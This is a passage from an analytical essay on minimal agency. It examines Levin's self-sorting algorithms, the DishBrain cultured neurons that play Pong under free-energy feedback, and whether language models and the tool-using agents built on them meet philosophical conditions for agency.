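| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The control peaks, rather than 0.5, are the fair baseline, so the effect is between 0.04 and 0.12. With 100 runs of each kind, that is too large to be due to chance.

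A list of six numbers shows how clusters can form and dissolve. In the list 4 1 6 3 2 5, the odd numbers follow selection sort and the even numbers follow bubble sort, so no two neighbours follow the same rule. A selection number can reach its place in one long swap, so the odd numbers may finish first. In that case, the 1 swaps with the 4, the 3 with the 4, and the 5 with the 6, which gives 1 3 5 4 2 6, with the odd numbers on the left and the even numbers on the right. The even numbers then move one place at a time until the list reads 1 2 3 4 5 6 and the two kinds alternate again. The clusters came from a difference in speed and did not require any way of detecting which rule a neighbouring number followed.

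Zhang and colleagues considered this explanation themselves. Selection lists needed an average of 1,096 swaps, fewer than half as many as the others. The researchers used repeated values to see whether clusters would last if sorting did not break them up. If the fast fives reach their block first, they fill its left side, and the slow fives end up behind them. Equal numbers never swap, so this arrangement is permanent. The final share was 0.65 for bubble with selection and 0.70 for insertion with selection; it would be about 0.8 if the fast numbers always arrived first. The clusters did not last in the mixture of bubble and insertion. Zhang and colleagues concede that efficiency can explain this pattern.

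Bubble sort and insertion sort need almost the same number of swaps, yet a mixture of the two also shows a little clustering early in the run. Their speeds still differ at first, because bubble numbers can move immediately, while most insertion numbers have to wait until everything to their left is in order. This probably explains the early clustering, though nobody seems to have tested it. A direct test would give every number the bubble rule but let half of them act only every second turn. If the fast and slow numbers separated, a difference in speed would be enough to produce clustering. The timing in the original study is also worth checking, because each number ran as a separate thread, and a program's rules don't normally determine the order in which a computer runs threads.

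Levin raises another possible explanation in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. He asks Friston whether numbers might "prefer" neighbours with the same rule because such neighbours are more predictable. This would be a form of surprise minimisation. Friston encourages the idea, saying one could treat each number as having a Markov blanket, with its neighbours' values as its sensations and its own value as its action. But he adds that the free-energy principle is "just a description" of things that organise themselves, and that teleology enters only in conversation.

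Friston also suggests looking for an energy function that sorting minimises, perhaps the squared differences between neighbours. That function would not work, because a reversed list scores as well as a sorted one. The number of wrongly ordered pairs is a suitable alternative, since it reaches zero only when the list is sorted and no swap raises it. Using it does not require assuming that any number in the list predicts its neighbours.

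In the same conversation, Levin says that clustering goes higher when values repeat. The study's peaks do not support this, since two of the three are slightly lower with repeated values. Repetition does let some clusters survive to the end of the sort.

### From sorting to a Platonic space

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote of "the beginnings of minimal agency" and warned that building a machine may not be enough to understand its capabilities. They also said that there was no magic, since everything that happened was in some way a consequence of the algorithms' rules.

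Levin goes further in *Ingressing Minds* (2025), where he argues against the view that genes and environment fully account for living minds. He claims that "some of the causal input into mind and life originates outside the physical world" (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space*). He places its source in a Platonic space, an ordered realm of patterns that includes mathematical truths and, he proposes, kinds of mind. He regards the distinction between machines and organisms as artificial because both draw on this space. This revives the old claim that the two are alike, but bases it on a shared source of patterns instead of feedback. Levin calls the model speculative in the show notes to a talk, *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*.

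The sorting study is one of Levin's main examples. He told Thought Economics that sorting algorithms "do things that are not in the code", and that competencies must have a source besides design, evolution and training. He calls these behaviours, which the programmer neither requested nor forbade, "side-quests", and he extends the argument to language models.

Programs have many consequences that their programmers never wrote down. The clusters aren't written into the code, but neither is the figure of 2,475 swaps, which follows from the bubble rule and the average disorder of a random list. Zhang and colleagues found the clusters by running ordinary code on an ordinary computer, which only carried out its instructions. This counts against Levin's further claim that the standard model of computation fails to capture what sorting algorithms do.

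Levin could answer that this concedes his point, because the 2,475 comes from mathematics and neither a programmer nor evolution decided it. His favourite example is the cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years, which is thought to keep them out of step with predators. He says the explanation for why those numbers work is mathematical, because they are prime. He argues that if the primes were different, cicadas would emerge at different times, but nothing in the physical world could change the primes. In his newsletter post *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he counts such patterns as causes because, on his account, A causes B if changing A would have changed B.

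The test works for the sorting rule because an experimenter can change the rule, run the program again and see different clusters. Nobody can change arithmetic this way, and it is not clear that "if 13 were not prime" describes any possible situation. One can accept that some explanations are mathematical without accepting a realm from which mathematics acts on lists. Assuming such a realm has so far led to no predictions about sorting that the rules do not already imply.

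Published criticism of the study seems to be scarce. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a forum post by a user called vladiim, relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that by making each number act for itself, Levin stopped studying the classical algorithms and began studying systems of many simple agents, which people have known since the 1970s to produce unexpected patterns. The objection is fair as a complaint about novelty and applies to Levin's remark that people do not know what bubble sort does, but it does not apply to the drops in sortedness, which the classical versions also show. The post also claims that agents with different strategies will "of course" segregate, but this still needs an explanation, which the difference in speed provides.

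### Telling a surprise from a goal

Zhang and colleagues use "goal" to mean a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges. They call this the minimal cybernetic sense of the word and cite the 1943 essay for it. They also describe their rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", although Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour guided by feedback. But the bubble rule does use local feedback, because after every swap it compares a number with its new neighbours and acts on the difference, though the code does not check the order of the whole list.

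Order is a goal of a bubble list by this minimal standard, because the list will sort itself again if someone scrambles it. The programmer set that goal by choosing the direction of the comparison, and can reverse it by changing one symbol. When Zhang and colleagues gave half the numbers the opposite direction, the lists settled between the two orders. For example, sortedness was 74% when bubble numbers sorted upwards and insertion numbers downwards.

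Zhang and colleagues suggest that clustering may "aim for" a particular value, such as 0.69, and Levin compares clustering to a hidden motivation. Levin's test for a goal is to obstruct the system and see whether it still reaches the goal. The group tested sorting this way, using frozen numbers, but reported no such test of clustering.

One version of the test needs no experiment. In a sorted list with repeated values, the fast fives might stand to the left of the slow ones. Shuffling the fives among themselves breaks up the cluster but leaves the list in order. Equal numbers never swap, so nothing moves and the cluster does not re-form. If someone instead separates the fast and slow numbers completely, they stay separated, with clustering well above 0.69. Sorting corrects errors of order but not changes in clustering, so the clusters are a by-product of how the list was sorted.

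Biologists could use the same method on living tissue, where nobody knows the rules in advance. Zhang and colleagues predict that if stem cells from two flatworm species were mixed in one body, they would form islands of tissue, each with the identity of one species, even without special molecules to make like cells stick together. Biologists could test this and, if the islands appeared, break them up to see whether the cells rebuilt them. But cells that merely stick to their own kind could also rebuild an island, much as bubble sort restores a list's order, so rebuilding would show regulation no higher on Levin's scale than a thermostat's.

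## Cultured neurons playing Pong

The free-energy descriptions of the governor and the flatworm came after other people had worked out what those systems do. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, including Friston, instead used the free-energy principle to design an experiment, reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). They connected a layer of living neurons to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, in a system called DishBrain. They reasoned from the principle that neurons should learn to avoid unpredictable stimulation, so they delivered such stimulation after every miss. They reported that the neurons' play improved within minutes. The improvement is probably real, but the experiment did not show that unpredictability caused it.

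### The game as the neurons received it

Some chips held about 800,000 neurons from the cortex of mouse embryos. Others held about a million human neurons, grown from stem cells made from skin. Each chip had about 26,000 electrodes in an area of 8 square millimetres.

The software stimulated the culture through eight electrodes in a "sensory" area. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicated how near it was, rising from 4 a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle. Other electrodes recorded from two sets of "motor" regions. Every hundredth of a second, the software counted the spikes in each set and moved the paddle up if one set was more active and down if the other was. It also rescaled the activity of each set, because a culture with lopsided activity would otherwise drive the paddle in only one direction.

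When the paddle met the ball, all eight sensory electrodes delivered the same burst together, at 75 millivolts and 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, randomly chosen electrodes fired at random times for four seconds, at 150 millivolts and 5 pulses a second. A four-second pause followed, and then the ball set off again in a random direction.

### Why a miss brought noise

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) points out that trainers can reward animals with food, but nobody knows what would reward a dish of neurons. The free-energy principle suggests using unpredictable input as a punishment instead. If neurons act to reduce surprise, this should work whatever else they seek or avoid.

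The input after a miss has to be random so that perception cannot make it predictable. The same burst follows every hit, so a culture that has learned the pattern can give it a probability near 1 and a surprise near zero. After a miss, each pulse may come from any of the eight electrodes. Even a culture that had learned this rule perfectly could give the right electrode a probability of only 1/8, so each pulse would have a surprise of at least ln 8, or about 2.1. The culture can avoid this surprise only by acting, in this case by hitting the ball.

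The idea of training neurons through feedback is older than DishBrain. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025) reviews earlier work by Potter, DeMarse, Chao and others, who connected cultures to artificial bodies and used stimulation to shape the cultures' behavior. The free-energy principle's contribution to DishBrain was the choice of unpredictability as the penalty.

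### How much the cultures improved

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the last fifteen. Their main measure was rally length, the number of hits before a miss, which rose in cultures of both human and mouse cells. Calculated from the reported test statistics (*t* = 10.44 over 138 human sessions and 6.15 over 101 mouse sessions), the average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains for human cells and 0.6 times for mouse cells.

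These are respectable effects, but the cultures did not become good players. In a follow-up from the same group, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) reported an average of about 69 rallies per session. Excluding eight seconds for the noise and pause after each miss, the cultures missed about once every nine seconds of play.

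The significance levels also look stronger than the evidence behind them. The reported probability of the human cells' result arising by chance is about 4 in 10¹⁹, calculated as if the 138 sessions were independent. They came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another. Kagan and colleagues did not randomise the experiments or blind the people who ran them, though they blinded the analysis where they could.

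In the first five minutes, human cultures did worse than mouse cultures and worse than chips that contained no cells, so part of their gain was a recovery from a poor start. By the end, they had slightly longer rallies than the mouse cultures. They also missed fewer first serves than every control group, while the mouse cultures had more long rallies than every control group. Kagan and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better than rodent ones. But the two kinds of culture also differed in preparation and age (mouse cells were ready after about 10 days, human cells after about 80), so the comparison is weak evidence of a difference between species.

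### What the controls rule out

In the main experiment, Kagan and colleagues compared the cultures to chips and programs that had no working neurons, and to "rest" sessions in which a culture moved the paddle but received no signals. In a second experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, they changed the feedback.

| Condition | What happened after a miss | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
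| Neurons, full game | Random pulses, pause, new ball | Yes |
| Neurons at rest | No stimulation at any time | No |
| Growth medium or kidney cells | As in the full game | No |
| Random noise in software | No cells to stimulate | No |
| Neurons, silent feedback | Silence, new ball | No |
| Neurons, no feedback | The ball bounced off the back wall and play went on | No |

One possible explanation for the result is that the recording electrodes picked up the stimulation, which can make the chip seem to respond to the ball without any help from the cells. During pilot tests, the group found that its method of filtering out its own pulses was failing, so it switched to one that ignored all motor activity whenever the software sent a stimulus. Leakage is unlikely to explain the result, because chips with kidney cells or only culture medium did not improve in the final version. Frequent paddle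 movement is also an unlikely explanation, because the paddle driven by software noise moved the most and did no better than the other controls.

Adaptation to noisy input is harder to exclude. Cultures without feedback received the ball signal for 20 minutes and did not improve, so that signal alone is not enough to produce improvement. But they never received the strong random pulses, which might change a culture even when they don't follow a miss. Kagan and colleagues found that cultures with uneven activity in the two sets of motor regions had shorter rallies. Anything that evened out the activity could therefore lengthen rallies without the culture learning where the ball was. One could test this by giving each culture the feedback recorded from another culture's game, so that it received equally strong noise at times unrelated to its own misses. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation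 decoupled from the game as future work.

Even if only noise after a culture's own misses improves its play, the noise could still work by disruption. The noise after a miss would disrupt the connections between the neurons, while a hit would leave them alone or strengthen them, so over many rallies the culture would spend more time in arrangements that hit the ball. Ashby's homeostat settled in much this way, through random rewiring, without predicting anything. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the predictable bursts may stabilise connections and the random pulses destabilise them, and they treat this as a possible mechanism behind the free-energy account. But if the homeostat's mechanism is enough to explain the improvement, the neurons need no model of the game.

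The experiment cannot separate these accounts because the two kinds of feedback differed in more than predictability. The random pulses had twice the voltage of the burst, came at a twentieth of its rate, and continued for forty times as long. The silent condition does not help much, because it removed both the burst after a hit and the random pulses after a miss. A better test would deliver the strong pulses in the same order after every miss. On the free-energy account, a culture that learned the order could predict the pulses, so they should lose much of their effect. On the disruption account, they should work about as well as before.

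### Measuring surprise in a dish

Kagan and colleagues also looked for surprise in the cultures' own activity. They estimated the probability *p* of a spike in each short interval and calculated the entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. But after they adjusted for the number of spikes, entropy was higher after a silent gap than after the random pulses, even though cultures with silent feedback did not improve. They acknowledge that the entropy inside a culture does not simply match the entropy of its input, and they call the findings supportive but not conclusive.

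The measure is a weak stand-in for surprise anyway. It depends on how often spikes occur, not their order. A neuron that fires in every second interval scores 1 bit, the maximum, and so does one that fires at random with a probability of one half in each interval. Disordered activity also differs from input that is improbable under a model, a distinction that mattered for the brain under psychedelics too.

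In the abstract of the preprint, which has the same title, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2021) said they were applying a "previously untestable theory". The published abstract omits the phrase. They did test the hypothesis that neurons in a dish change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, and the hypothesis could have failed. Its failure would not have refuted the free-energy principle, which would also apply to a culture that never learns Pong. The principle deserves credit for suggesting the experiment, as cybernetics does for its hypothesis about the cerebellum.

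### Whose goal was it?

Kagan and colleagues write accurately of "externally defined goal-directed behavior", since they decided that hitting the ball was success and which parts of the chip would count as senses and muscles. They could also have swapped the two kinds of feedback, which on their account should teach a culture to miss. But if neurons do avoid unpredictable input, the experimenters did not give them that tendency. The culture would then be like a dog that does a trick its owner chose to get a biscuit the dog itself wants. This would put it above a thermostat on Levin's scale of persuadability.

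It is less clear that the cultures learned in Simondon's sense. Adapting to a single game is closer to what he called *dressage*. The cultures also seemed to start over each session, since Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from day to day.

### "Sentience" and "intelligence"

The published title describes the neurons as sentient, which many people take to mean able to feel. Thirty researchers objected in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the negative reaction among scientists was legitimate and that the claim that a layer of neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior" raised serious concerns. An outside neuroscientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the work "super cool" but described what the cells did as simple circuit responses.

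Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had not set out to create a stir. They said they had meant "sentience" as a deflationary technical term, like "surprise" or "beliefs" in the free-energy literature, and had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They noted that researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. They also conceded that their introduction had left out earlier work that Balci and colleagues identified.

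A glossary would prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not make this definition a good one. Watt's governor responds to the engine without adapting, so it does not meet the definition. Ashby's homeostat does adapt and seems to meet it, so anyone who accepts the definition should be willing to call the homeostat sentient, which few readers of the title would have guessed. The reply cites work on basal cognition by Levin and others as part of the same search for common ground between physics, biology and psychology. The definition has the same problem as Levin's broad use of "cognition", because the word attracts attention through its ordinary meaning but is used in a technical sense that is easy to satisfy.

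### From the dish to a product

Khajehnejad and colleagues' 2025 follow-up compared the cultures with three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards. Each algorithm got 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in a session. Only the cultures' rallies became significantly longer, and the cultures finished ahead whether the algorithms received a picture of the game or just the ball's position. With more training, the algorithms overtook them. The comparison mostly shows how slowly such algorithms learn at first. A one-line program that always moved the paddle toward the ball should beat both the cultures and the algorithms from the first serve.

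They also found that activity at different recording sites became more strongly correlated during play but not at rest. This suggests that the network reorganised itself. But the resting cultures received no stimulation, so stimulation, rather than learning, might have caused the change.

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, has since turned the idea into a computer, the CL1, which TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) describes as the company's first commercial system. Each unit holds around 200,000 neurons and can keep them alive for up to six months, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*. A rack of 20 units has been running at the National University of Singapore since August 2026. The company says the machines save energy, but Nexithon Technologies' *The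 Biological Data Center* (2026) notes that no published benchmark supports this. Cortical Labs' website says its neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong", which leaves out the feedback that the experimenters designed to teach them.

Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, a Turkish news report, describes newer research with the CL1 in Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. The group uses reservoir computing, in which a network turns incoming signals into complicated patterns and only a separate output layer learns to interpret them. Its preprint reports that the neurons can process information nonlinearly and retain it briefly. The group also trained the system to play the racing game Mario Kart, and says that this method takes minutes where training the neurons themselves could take days.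 That speed is useful, but the method achieves it by training the output layer instead of the neurons.

The same question arises for brain organoids, small balls of lab-grown brain tissue. McRae (2026) reports in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* that millimetre-wide organoids processed touch signals from Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined several of them. The accuracy score alone does not show how much of this result came from the tissue and how much from a program that read its activity.

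### What follows for silicon

Machines without living cells also play Pong. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* describes a silicon chip with artificial spiking neurons that learns to follow the ball from a reward that depends on how closely it aims. *Physical Implementation of Optical Material‐Based Neural Networks Processing Enabled by Long‐Persistent Luminescence* describes a network that plays by computing with the afterglow of a luminescent material. Playing Pong is therefore poor evidence of agency in neurons or in anything else.

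If further experiments supplied the missing controls and showed that neurons do avoid unpredictable input, this would be a discovery about living cortical neurons, not about silicon. An artificial network changes according to the learning rule its designers give it. If they choose a rule that reduces free energy, they have made unpredictable input a punishment, and the network's success will show that their program works. Under a different rule, such as the one used in the reward-driven chip, there is no reason to expect the network to avoid noise for its own sake.

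Success would not settle whether a silicon system could be conscious either. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* says that no definitive answer is possible at present, because researchers disagree about the minimal conditions for consciousness. DishBrain does not resolve that disagreement, because it measured electrical activity and whether a paddle hit a ball.

Researchers could still help explain the living network by simulating neurons whose connections strengthen and weaken in ordinary ways, without programming them to predict anything, and giving them DishBrain's feedback. If the simulated neurons' rallies grew longer, as the cultures' did, disruption would be enough to explain the improvement, and the culture's play would give us no more reason to call it an agent than we have to call Ashby's homeostat one.

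## Language models and the AI agents built on them

The neurons in DishBrain received signals that depended on what they had just done. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begins its training on text that people have already written, and nothing the model computes can change that text. For this reason, Friston and several colleagues have called generative AI passive. But developers now also run language models in loops with tools and memory, where the models receive the results of what they do. Some philosophers and biologists deny that this makes the models agents, because they neither maintain themselves nor set their own goals. Levin thinks nobody yet has good criteria for deciding.

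### Next-token prediction and surprise

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses OpenAI's GPT-3 as its standard example. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and for any passage it computes the probability that each of them comes next. During training, a program calculates an error by comparing these probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts each of the model's 175 billion parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

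Engineers call the error the loss. It equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the actual token, so the loss is the token's surprise under the model.

Suppose the training text has many passages like "The room was cold, so she lit the", and the next word is "fire" in 60% of them, "stove" in 30% and "boiler" in 10%. An untrained model that treats all 50,257 tokens as equally likely has a loss of about 10.8, whatever the next word is. A model that gives the three words exactly these probabilities has losses of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, or 0.90 on average, which is the lowest average possible. A model that gives "fire" a probability of 98% and the other two words 1% each has a very low loss when the word is "fire", but its average loss is 1.85. Training therefore pushes the model toward the real frequencies.

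Programmers wrote the formula for surprise into the training code, whereas Baltieri and colleagues supplied it themselves when they interpreted the governor. A language model computes the probability of each token directly, so it does not need free energy as a bound on surprise.

The likeness to active inference covers only half of the theory, however. The training text is fixed, so the program can reduce surprise only by changing the model. In Bruineberg's terms, next-token training produces an honest scientist rather than a crooked one. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, points out that a language model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, while an organism's also depend on the requirement that its sensations stay within their normal range. If a story describes a house on fire, a good language model may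 predict that the roof will fall in. A householder who behaves as active inference describes expects her house to remain standing, and calls the fire brigade to make the expectation come true.

Later stages of training add something closer to a preference. People rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings as rewards. A common method also penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities. Suppose the original model gives a polite reply a probability of 0.2 and a rude one 0.8. If the polite reply gets a reward of 1 and the rude one gets 0, and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the best compromise between reward and penalty is to multiply the polite reply's probability by *e*² and rescale, which raises it to 0.65. The developers' preference for politeness has become an expectation in the model, like the householder's preference for warmth. Kenny cites work showing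 that many algorithms for learning from rewards can be written as problems of this kind, minimising a divergence under constraints.

### The model, the training process and the agent

People use "language model" loosely for several systems, and the vocabulary of active inference applies differently to each.

| System | What it would sense | What it would act on | What it would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
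| A trained model producing text | The text so far, including its own output | The text, one token at a time | Text that its training made probable |
| The training process | The training text, and later ratings and rewards | The model's parameters | A low loss or a high reward, as developers define them |
| A model in a loop with tools and memory | Instructions, notes and results from tools | Files, websites and other programs | The outcome that its instructions describe, subject to its training |

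A trained model's preference for probable text is very weak, because the model does nothing to make the text probable again after a disruption. A thermostat counteracts the cold from an open window, but if someone inserts a line of verse into a news report, a model that has learned only to predict text will tend to continue in verse. Training does use negative feedback to reduce errors, but it corrects the model and leaves the world that the text describes unchanged.

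A language model's parameters stay fixed while it produces text. Barandiaran and Almendros note that GPT-3 keeps no memory of earlier steps except the text itself, which it processes again for each new token. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

They list five things that developers add to turn such a model into an agent: a longer memory, prompts to plan first, prompts to check its own output, tools, and other agents to work with. A controlling program gives the model a task, carries out any command the model writes, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. To repair software, for example, the model may run a test, receive an error message, change a line of code and run the test again. The failed test serves the same purpose as the thermostat's temperature reading. Whoever assigned the task set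 the target, and the developers decided which tools and notes belong to the agent.

### The argument that generative AI is passive

*Generating Meaning* (2024, first published online in 2023), by Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston, compares generative AI with living things as active inference describes them. *Predictive Minds* (2023), by Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, summarises its argument that organisms and AI systems both use generative models but acquire them differently. An organism acts on its surroundings and predicts what will happen, so it grounds its knowledge in sensing and moving. This gives it a core understanding of the world and a sense that some things matter, and its later knowledge builds on both.

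Three of the five return to the subject in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025). They say that current models cannot choose what to read or ignore, and so cannot direct their own learning. An animal can, and even a glance is an action that determines what it will see next. An animal also senses the state of its own body, and so can tell what is good or bad for it, and it has signals that distinguish the effects of its own movements from other events. They ask whether an AI could learn how to make a chair from a book about carpentry.

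The argument combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about what matters to the learner. The claim about knowledge has some force, because observation alone can mislead. A record of when a boiler runs will show it running mostly on cold days, and a careless learner might conclude that boilers make houses cold. Someone who switches the boiler on and waits will find that it warms the house. But books also report what happens when people switch boilers on. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that a large and varied enough dataset might make acting unnecessary, but they suspect that a system that cannot experiment will not be able to go beyond what people already know.

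Kulveit and colleagues reply that passivity is a matter of degree. A language model's output affects the world when people publish it, follow its plans, feed it to other software or pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects appear in text that developers later use for training. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call the outputs the "action states" of a Markov blanket and the training text its sensory states. In their view, language models in 2023 mainly lacked fast feedback from the effects of their actions, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

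This description also fits an encyclopaedia. Its articles influence what people write, and its editors read some of that writing before preparing the next edition, yet nobody thinks the encyclopaedia acts. The speed of the loop therefore matters more than its existence, as Kulveit and colleagues recognise.

Kulveit and colleagues also use active inference to make predictions, which most redescriptions don't do. One is that a system can learn a rich model of the world just by minimising prediction error. They cite evidence for this but admit that the prediction is obvious in hindsight. They also suggest that language models would state fewer falsehoods as fact if their training documents were presented in a more orderly way, which developers could test. They compare training to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to a different year and different speakers, so that a listener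 could hardly tell fantasy from current affairs.

Their boldest prediction is that as the loop tightens, models will learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody intends it. This does not follow from next-token training alone. Suppose two models predict existing text equally well, but one gives answers that lead its users to write more predictably. Next year's text will be easier to predict, but this year's training does not reward the model for that, because it compares predictions only with text that already exists. A competitor's model would benefit just as much from the more predictable text. When developers instead reward a model for the results of its actions, those results affect how its parameters change. That kind of training is more likely to produce a tendency to change the world, and developers choose what it rewards.

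### How far the agents of 2026 meet the condition

Pezzulo and colleagues do not require a physical body. Their example of interactive learning without one is a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice helps. An AI agent with tools already meets part of the requirement for interaction, since it can choose which file to open or what to search for, and it receives the results. It can also use actions to learn about itself. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and can find herself on the screens by waving a hand. Similarly, an agent that does not know which of several folders it is working in can create a file and see where it appears.

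Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

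These results make outdated a remark by Barandiaran and Almendros, who wrote that it was too early to say whether language models could operate even "as if" they were agents. They worried that errors would accumulate, and gave the example of a cook who is 98% accurate but whose cake still ends up in the fridge. A cook who gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake has an even chance of completing a recipe of 34 steps. If the same cook notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the recipe can have about 346 steps with the same chance of success. An agent that completes long tasks must therefore make very few errors or correct many of those it makes. If it corrects them, it is using feedback from its own actions, which even a thermostat does.

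What an agent finds out during a task usually goes into its text and notes and doesn't change the model's parameters. Developers can also train a model by letting it attempt tasks with tools and adjusting its parameters according to the outcome. Some of the model's knowledge then comes from acting on software, which probably improves its grasp of programming more than its grasp of what makes a chair collapse.

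The claim about what matters to the learner is harder to answer. An agent may receive a warning that it has nearly used up its time or computing budget, but running out does not damage it. Like the control centre of the electricity grid in Nave's example, it can resume when the supply returns.

*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) proposes making something matter to an artificial agent by requiring it to minimise expected free energy, the free energy that it predicts its actions will lead to. This requirement would serve as the agent's own norm. The paper considers the objection that such a system might only model autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. How serious this objection is depends on the property being modelled, since a simulated calculation is a real calculation but a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A program could be autonomous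 if autonomy is a way of regulating behaviour, but it could only simulate autonomy if autonomy requires a body that keeps rebuilding itself. In either case, programmers would have given the agent both the requirement and the preferences needed to calculate expected free energy.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set out to replace the loose definitions then common in AI and robotics. They thought most of these relied on words such as "action" and "goal" that also needed defining. They proposed that an agent must meet three conditions:

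- **Individuality:** it distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer to do so.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it.
- **Normativity:** it regulates this activity according to norms.

They support the condition of individuality with an argument about observers. Someone can group a desk, a lamp and a computer together as a workplace, but nothing in the objects themselves makes them one system. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, since a robot could depend on self-defining people for its identity and still act.

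The asymmetry condition corrects the 1943 ranking of behaviour, which classed a soaring bird as passive because the bird supplies none of the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that a gliding bird makes small movements to use the wind for its own flight. So being the source of an action cannot just mean supplying the energy. They also doubt that one can identify the source by testing statistically whether changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings.

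According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to maintain itself, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, and it changes how it swims accordingly. The definition does not require an agent to be alive. It also allows for a network of habits that sustains itself in a similar way. For instance, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher maintains that identity by doing philosophy.

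Barandiaran and Almendros then apply the conditions to ChatGPT. It fails the condition of individuality because people build and maintain it. They add that it is hard to say what the system is, since the candidates include the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, and the hardware. It fails the condition of normativity because its loss function comes from outside and nothing threatens its existence if it does badly. They find that it partly meets the condition of asymmetry, because a prompt sets it going but its own output then influences what it does next. Tools and memory increase this influence.

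In their evidence on norms, Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a language model can identify its mistakes when someone asks, but never "realizes" them unprompted. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of newer "reasoning" models, which developers have trained to evaluate their work as they go. Such a model can abandon a faulty line of argument without a new prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros can still argue that it is applying a standard its trainers supplied, but not that it needs a person to point out each failure.

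A more general reply is that this definition makes self-maintenance part of agency, and so rules out nearly every artefact before anyone examines what it can do. A person who buys a house on a client's behalf is the client's agent, although the goal is not his own. This is a fair point about the word, but the definition still identifies a real difference. Suppose an AI agent had to earn money to rent the computers it ran on, and stopped when it could not pay. Its activity would then depend on its own success, which would make it more like the bacterium than ChatGPT is. But someone could still restart it from a saved copy a year later, which is impossible with a starved bacterium.

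Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". They say that training on human writing has given its output the structure of purposeful activity, although the program has no purpose of its own. They don't infer from this that language models are trivial. They take the phrase "mode of existence" from Simondon and share his aim of describing a machine as the kind of thing it is.

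Simondon might have objected to the word "automaton", which for him suggested a machine whose course is fixed in advance. A program that accepts instructions in ordinary language has a wide margin of indetermination. The rest of his argument applies better to language models in use than to their training. Training changes every parameter, but afterwards new information changes only what the model writes, not the structure that processes the information. Simondon's conversion requires that structure to change too.

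### Jaeger on goals from outside

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that present language models are not autonomous agents. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no algorithm can be one, however large, even if engineers put it in a robot. He starts from autopoiesis, the idea that an organism produces itself, and argues that this gives the organism a goal nobody gave it, to go on existing. To do so it must act, and it needs some way to anticipate the results, even one as simple as a bacterium's mechanism for following food. An algorithm, by contrast, receives its instructions, data, objective and computing environment from people, and Jaeger concludes that if it acts at all, it always acts on behalf of an agent.

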